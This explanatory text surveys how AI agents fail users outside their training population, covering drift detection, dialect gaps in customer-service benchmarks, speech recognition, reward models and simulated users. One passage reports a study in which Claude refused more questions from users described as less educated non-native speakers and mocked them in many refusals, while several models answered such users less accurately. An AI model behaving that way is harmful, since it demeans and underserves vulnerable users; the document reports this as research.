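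*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tests a single type directly. One of its scores divides the probability the type assigned to the partner's move by the probability the type assigned to the move it considered most likely. The table applies this score to an example from the paper.

| Move | Predicted probability of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score |
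|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.47. A partner of this type would average 0.81 and score 0.47 or lower only about 0.3% of the time, so five moves are enough to doubt that the partner is of this type. The full method combines several scores, generates moves that a matching partner might have made, and rejects the type if the p-value falls below 1%.

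In simulations with partners who ignored the agent's actions, the method was nearly always right with most combinations of scores. With partners who reacted to the agent, it often failed to reject a wrong type, because some differences appear only after actions that the agent never takes. In the shop, for example, an agent that never asks a question can't learn whether a customer would answer it. The method did better when the agent acted at random.

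These results are averages over 10,000 moves between programs, so the method could remain undecided for the first 500 moves and lose only five percentage points, but most people would have left by then. There is less evidence for conversations. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) notes that most change detectors were designed for long streams of data, and that researchers rarely compare them with trivial rules in dialogues of about ten messages. An agent that concludes a customer fits none of the types it knows could ask a question, take the safest action, or pass the customer to a person.

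### Changes in what people want

In a covariate shift, the mix of users or requests changes, but each kind of user still wants the same thing. In a preference shift, the same kind of user making the same request wants something different. If customers who ask "Can I return this?" used to want a refund and now want an exchange, their messages may stay the same, so neither MMD nor a classifier applied to the messages can detect the change.

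Researchers have simulated both sudden and gradual preference shifts. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) labels the preferred answers to a fixed set of prompts by helpfulness before a certain date and by safety after it. In *PEARL* (2026), 75% of simulated users reverse their preferences over three rounds and then keep the new ones. Every method's average reward fell sharply during those rounds. The paper's own method then recovered from 0.589 to 0.641, finishing 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method. Real preferences rarely reverse so completely, and a smaller change would be harder to notice in the rewards.

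To separate the two kinds of shift, the shop needs feedback or outcomes for each type of customer. Suppose its success rates with types 1 to 4 were 95, 90, 80 and 70%, which made 90% overall with the original shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5%. The shares are now 40, 30, 25 and 5%, and the overall rate has fallen to 80%. With the old success rates, the new mix would have given 88.5%. The change in mix therefore accounts for 1.5 points of the fall, and the other 8.5 come from worse results within the types. Those worse results could come from customers wanting something new, a faulty update to the agent, or the arrival of a subgroup that the four types don't distinguish.

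### People who leave and data nobody keeps

All these tests use data from people who are still using the agent. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model what happens when people leave because it serves them badly:

users next month = users this month × share who stay + new users

Suppose 1,000 new customers of each of two kinds arrive every month. Each month the agent fails 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, and the customers it fails leave. The customer base settles at 10,000 of the first kind and 2,000 of the second, so the second kind makes up half of new customers but a sixth of the customers in the logs. The failure rate in the logs is 17%, although it would be 30% if both kinds counted equally. If the second kind stops coming, the failure rate eventually drops to 10% and the agent appears to have improved.

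Retraining on the logs can make this worse. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but chance differences led the model to favour one, and after 500 rounds the other had almost disappeared. The researchers also had crowdworkers copy tweets in African-American or standard American English with an autocomplete system, and collected 1,000 responses on whether the crowdworkers would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, training that gave more weight to examples the model handled badly raised the share who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The researchers simulated the long-term effects from these answers and didn't observe anyone leaving.

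A developer can look for people missing from its user base by comparing new users with those who return and by surveying people who have left. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline also helps, because comparing it only with the previous month may miss a gradual loss of users.

Privacy limits what the developer can compare. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026), Levit, Ledgard and colleagues at Microsoft monitor an assistant whose conversations they may not read. A language model inside the protected system describes each interaction by 21 features, such as intent, formality and expected length, and only these descriptions leave the system. Each day, programs total the descriptions and compare the results with the company's test data. To calculate an alignment score, they divide the measured distance between the two by the average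 distance after randomly shuffling the shares among the categories, then subtract the result from one. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and synthetic test data scored about 0.9. Unlike shuffling users in the MMD test, shuffling categories doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so the score can't show whether the remaining difference is due to chance.

The daily totals cover only single features and pairs of features, so a developer can't use them to detect a group that is unusual only in a combination of three. The features also describe behaviour, so they don't identify older people or speakers of a particular dialect. To check on such groups, a developer could ask a sample of users to volunteer their age or dialect, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

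### What an alarm justifies

Populations change constantly, and many of the changes are harmless. For example, Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits because the sixes slanted differently, but this didn't affect the model's accuracy. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but is rarely enough on its own to justify retraining the agent.

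They suggest starting with the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new population. Someone labels these correctly, and the developer checks the model's answers against the labels. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. Levit and colleagues instead connect change to performance by checking which of their features are associated with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also let experts give more weight to features that matter more for quality, such as the user's intent.

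The shop could grade 50 conversations with the customers its classifier finds most unfamiliar. If the agent fails in about five of them, its usual rate, the shop can probably leave the agent as it is. If it fails in 20, the shop has good reason to hand such customers to human staff and add people like them to the training population. That 40% failure rate wouldn't apply to new customers in general, because the shop picked the most unusual ones. The shop should also grade a random sample of ordinary conversations, since customers whose preferences have changed may still look familiar to the classifier.

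## Failures among groups the training population left out

When an agent serves a group badly, its training population may have left that group out, but the failure alone doesn't prove it. The group's requests might be harder, for example, or the people who labelled the training data might have been biased against it. Only a few studies have tried to separate these explanations.

### Simulated customers and two American dialects

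*Lost in Simulation* tested whether an agent's results with simulated customers on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, predict its results with different groups of real people. The researchers ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent always failed to tasks it always completed. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was 50% by design.

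People then played the customer in four tasks each with the same agent. The American participants were white people who said they mostly used standard American English and Black people who said they mostly used African American English. This variety, which the study calls African American Vernacular English, has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except for speakers of African American English aged 55 or over, of whom the researchers found only 22. The last column shows how often the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging a lamp for the wrong model.

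| | Success | Calibration error | Right action, wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | 50.0% | – | 32.2% |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 | 25.2% |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 27.9% |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 24.5% |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 23.2% |
| African American English | 39.4% | 20.3 | 39.0% |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 | 36.8% |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 | 37.8% |
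| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 | 45.8% |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | 33.3% |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | 38.5% |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | 33.8% |

The two American groups differed by 11 points overall and by 19 points at age 55 and over. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of standard English. Differences between countries were not significant, but with groups of 40, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 11 points, so real differences can't be ruled out.

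### What the gap says about the test users and the agent

The simulated customers predicted average success almost perfectly for speakers of standard English but overestimated it by more than 10 points for speakers of African American English. A developer who checked the simulation only against the first group would have trusted its average. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators overestimate how well an agent does with people, but they compared the simulators with all their participants together. About a third of those participants were not white, so the average could hide a similar gap.

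The calibration error is the outcome calibration error defined earlier, in percentage points. If each difficulty level has equal weight, it can't be smaller than the difference between the average success rates, so about half of the 20.3 follows from the agent's lower success. The larger error doesn't show that simulated customers write more like speakers of standard English. The two American groups wrote very similarly by the study's measures. Speakers of African American English averaged 12.4 words per message and were polite in 19.7% of messages, compared with 12.6 words and 19.1% for the other group. The simulated customers were polite in 39.2%. A coverage score based on these features wouldn't distinguish the two groups, so it would miss the 11-point gap.

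All the calibration errors are probably somewhat too high. If the agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, it has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so the "0%" level probably includes some tasks on which the agent was unlucky. People would do better on those tasks even if the simulation were perfect, and American participants did succeed 31% of the time at that level. This bias affects every group, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

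The reason the agent did worse is less clear. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They held the user solely responsible in 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers, but did not break these figures down by dialect. An agent that repeated the details before acting would presumably catch some of these mistakes, so a failure caused by a user's error can also reflect a weakness in the agent.

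The study tested the coverage of the test users, not of the agent's training population, which OpenAI has not published. It also left out Black participants who mostly use standard English, so race and dialect always went together. The gap may come from wording or from something else that differs between the groups. To test this, researchers could rewrite the participants' messages in standard English without changing their meaning and send them to the agent again. If the agent still chose the wrong details, the dialect would not be the cause.

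### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The group was missing from training | Adding data from the group helps more than adding the same amount of other data |
| The group was present but outweighed | Giving its existing examples more weight helps, without any new data |
| The group's tasks are harder | The gap disappears when everybody has the same task, or skilled people show the same gap |
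| The model is too weak | A larger model trained on the same data closes the gap |
| The labels are biased | Training on labels from members of the group closes the gap |

Several explanations can be true at once. Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete experiment, described earlier, supports the second explanation, because reweighting the existing examples was enough to help.

These causes need different remedies. If biased raters caused the failure, collecting more examples from the same raters could make it worse. If the group was outweighed and the agent can't tell whom it is dealing with, giving one group more weight may worsen results for another.

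### Speech recognition

Speech recognition has the longest record of such failures. Its usual measure, the word error rate, is the number of words a system replaces, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on interviews and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples, compared with under 2% of the white speakers'.

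This gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases, so harder wording doesn't explain it. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) also describes a test in which the Black speakers' words were, on average, slightly easier for three language models to predict. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from how the speech sounded.

Some of the racial gap in error rates may come from the recordings. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on a collection of interviews with African Americans that Koenecke and colleagues had also used. The error rate was 56% for interviews taped in Princeville, North Carolina, and 29% for Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary. The documentary supplied only 316 utterances, from different conversations, but a difference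 this large suggests that the old tapes were a major problem. Comparisons between groups are unreliable if one group has worse recordings.

The gaps persist in newer systems. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English, most of them from people who speak English as a second language. In each dataset, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers of English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two datasets.

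Newer systems were sometimes much worse for particular accents. On one set of sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points from one system to the next. The two systems came from different companies with different aims, so the increase doesn't show that one company's product got worse. Metzger and colleagues also found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' reports covered a variety of accents. A developer who tests only standard accents won't notice this kind of increase in errors before release.

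Larger models have not solved the problem either. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) used 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers to measure how two features of the dialect affect speech recognition errors. The features were shortening the end of a word ("tes'" for "test") and omitting "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink. This counts against the idea that the models are just too weak, although the larger versions' training data may lack the same kinds of speech.

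Mojarad and Tang also report evidence for and against the missing-data explanation. African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in open collections of training text, and common quality filters remove it more often than standard English. But when other researchers trained a system on equal amounts of each dialect of Irish, it still performed worse on some dialects than others.

### Adding the missing speech

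*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues at Google, 2023) came close to a direct test. It reports that only 5% of the transcribed voice searches used for training came from southern states, and that a classifier labelled 2% of those as African American English, or about one recording in a thousand overall.

They then used the classifier to find about 8.4 million untranscribed recordings that probably contained African American English, some from the South and some from large cities. A larger model transcribed them, and the researchers trained the existing system further on the recordings and transcripts. The table shows word error rates on southern recordings of African American English and on recordings of other speakers, mostly of standard English.

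| Added recordings | African American English | Standard English | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 5.2% | 25% |
| Both sources | 6.0% | 5.2% | 15% |
| Large cities only | 6.3% | 5.4% | 17% |
| South only | 6.1% | 5.5% | 11% |

Adding both sources narrowed the gap from 1.3 to 0.8 points without measurably increasing errors for other speakers. On a second test set, based on large cities, the improvement was smaller. The error rate for African American English fell from 6.6% to 6.4%, while the rate for other speakers rose from 4.3% to 4.4%. When both groups said the same short phrases, the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for African American English and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for other speakers. The new data therefore improved recognition of sounds as well as prediction of likely words.

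The relative gap in the last column can be misleading. Training on Southern recordings alone produced the smallest gap, but both groups had higher error rates than when the system was trained on both sources. The gap is small partly because the system performed worse for speakers of standard English. A developer should therefore report each group's error rate as well as the gap.

The experiment supports the idea that missing coverage is part of the cause. But Garg and colleagues did not train a comparison system on 8.4 million extra recordings of standard English, so some of the gain might have come from additional training of any kind. They also used the same classifier to choose the training and test recordings, so speakers whose dialect it doesn't recognize are missing from both, and the results don't show whether the system improved for them.

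Li and colleagues found evidence for the second reservation when they trained Whisper further on part of their interview collection. Its average error rate on the rest of the interviews fell from 34% to 27%, but its error rate on the Princeville documentary rose from 29% to 82%. The model had probably adapted to the conditions of the interviews instead of learning the dialect in general. If they had tested it only on held-out interviews, the repair would have looked like a success. A developer therefore needs to test a repair on recordings of the same group from another source.

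A repair may reduce harm without eliminating it. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that Black tutors used higher-quality talk than white tutors in human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared when an automatic system scored machine transcripts. Training the speech recognizer on Black speakers reduced the bias and its effect on the scores but eliminated neither.

### Reward models and dialect

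A reward model that misjudges a dialect can pass the error on to every assistant trained with it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program with 20 grammar and spelling rules to translate the requests and answers into African American English. All 17 models chose the better answer less often on the translated text, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them.

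One model correctly favoured a refusal when asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The models also preferred replies in standard English when the request was written in African American English.

The program's version of the dialect may have caused some of this. In an earlier test, readers rated texts rewritten with the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. All 17 models scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals. But with 2,365 texts that people had written in African American English, paired with human translations, nine models scored the dialect higher, six scored standard English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most of these texts were tweets without a request, which reward models don't normally score. Given these limits, neither test establishes how the models treat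 real users.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found no consistent preference when it gave ten reward models the same correct answers to problems written in standard English and African American English. On average, the models scored answers higher when algorithm problems were in standard English, and slightly higher when logic and planning problems were in African American English. The differences were small, and one model's preference reversed after further training. Reward models' treatment of African American English is therefore unpredictable rather than uniformly negative.

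There is clearer evidence that language models solve problems less accurately in African American English. In Elle's tests, changing a problem from standard English to the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Misspelling it at random or translating it into another language lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so unusual-looking text alone doesn't explain the drop. The gap appeared in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5.

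This pattern is consistent with a lack of dialect text in the training data. On average, nine models gave each piece of text in the dialect version about 57% of the probability they gave in the standard version. Training on the two versions of a problem would also have changed the models in less similar ways than training on two unrelated problems in standard English. This suggests that training on a problem in one dialect may transfer poorly to the other. But Elle did not train any models, so these measurements can't show that adding dialect text would help.

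Biased labels are the main alternative to missing data as an explanation for reward models' failures. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference data but call this only a partial explanation. They cite research in which raters' prejudices affected how offensive they found the dialect. Having speakers of African American English judge the same pairs of answers as the usual raters would help separate the two explanations. If a reward model trained on their choices improved more than one trained on the same number of the usual raters' choices, biased labels would be part of the cause.

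### Answers for less educated and non-native users

A group can also receive worse answers because a model has learned a stereotype of it. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B, which have since been replaced by newer models. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English than with no description. On science questions, the drop was smaller and not significant for GPT-4.

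Claude refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It used condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In one refusal, it said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

The questions were identical for every user, so harder tasks can't explain the difference. A lack of knowledge can't explain it either in cases where the model gave another user the right answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training text may contain prejudice, and raters who know little about a topic may have rewarded answers that matched their mistaken beliefs. Testing the same model before and after preference training would show how much the second cause contributes.

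In this case, the model has learned something about less educated people, and some of it is demeaning, so the problem isn't simply that the group is missing. A language model wrote many of the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that these are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect. Real users seldom introduce themselves this way, though an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may gradually collect the same facts.

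### Older people and people with aphasia

Age alone did not lower success in *Lost in Simulation*. Speakers of standard English aged 55 and over did slightly better than those under 35. Across the two American dialect groups combined, the agent succeeded 45% of the time with both the youngest and the oldest participants. A developer who checked only age would miss that the agent succeeded on just a third of the requests from older speakers of African American English.

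With only 22 people in that group, the decline from 41.0% among the youngest speakers to 33.4% could be due to chance. The difference between the dialects at that age is better established (p = 0.001). The study doesn't show whether older speakers use more of the dialect, have less practice with chat windows, or differ in some other way. Recruiting more older speakers and measuring the dialect features in their messages would help tell these explanations apart.

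For people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, it is much more plausible that the speech itself is harder to recognize, because human listeners can also struggle to understand somebody who has trouble finding words. An audit should therefore compare a speech recognizer with human transcribers. If people can transcribe the recordings accurately and the recognizer can't, the speech is clear enough to recognize, and the developer can test whether adding similar recordings to the training data helps.

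Mei, Choi and colleagues warn in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that standard audits can hide harm to people with aphasia, who depend on the technology more than most people do. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. If someone says "on the on the rise" and the system writes "on the rise", two of the five words are missing, which is an error rate of 40%. Many speakers would prefer that transcript, but a doctor assessing their speech would need the repetition. Developers therefore have to find out what these users want from a transcript before measuring how well the system serves them.

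### Simulating the missing group

Recruiting people from every missing group is expensive, so a developer may ask a language model to imitate them. *Lost in Simulation* tried this by giving its simulated customers a typical name and a home city in India, Kenya or Nigeria. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

The improvement for India is doubtful. The agent's average success with the simulated Indian customers rose to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% with real ones. The calibration error could still fall because the researchers regrouped the tasks by difficulty after each change. The conversations contained no obvious stereotypes, but the researchers saw no signs that the customers came from different countries.

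Changing a specific behaviour worked about as well as naming a country. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of standard English. One simulated population can't match every group, and a correction for one group may worsen the match for another. Both experiments changed only the test users. None of the studies in this section trained an agent with simulated members of a missing group and then tested it with real members.

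Such training is risky because a model playing a less educated user may produce a caricature, as Claude's mocking imitations show. An agent trained with such users could learn to handle invented misspellings but still fail with real people. It might also learn that everyone in the group talks the same way. A program that applies every dialect rule wherever it fits may also produce exaggerated speech, with more dialect features than a real speaker would use.

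An agent that understands a dialect doesn't have to speak it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer who adds stand-ins for this group should ask its members which kind of reply they want.

Comparing simulated members of a group with real ones requires fewer people than training an agent with real people would. In *Lost in Simulation*, four tasks took each person 35 to 40 minutes, so a group of 40 would need about 25 hours in total. Their 160 conversations would measure the success rate to within about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one among older Americans.
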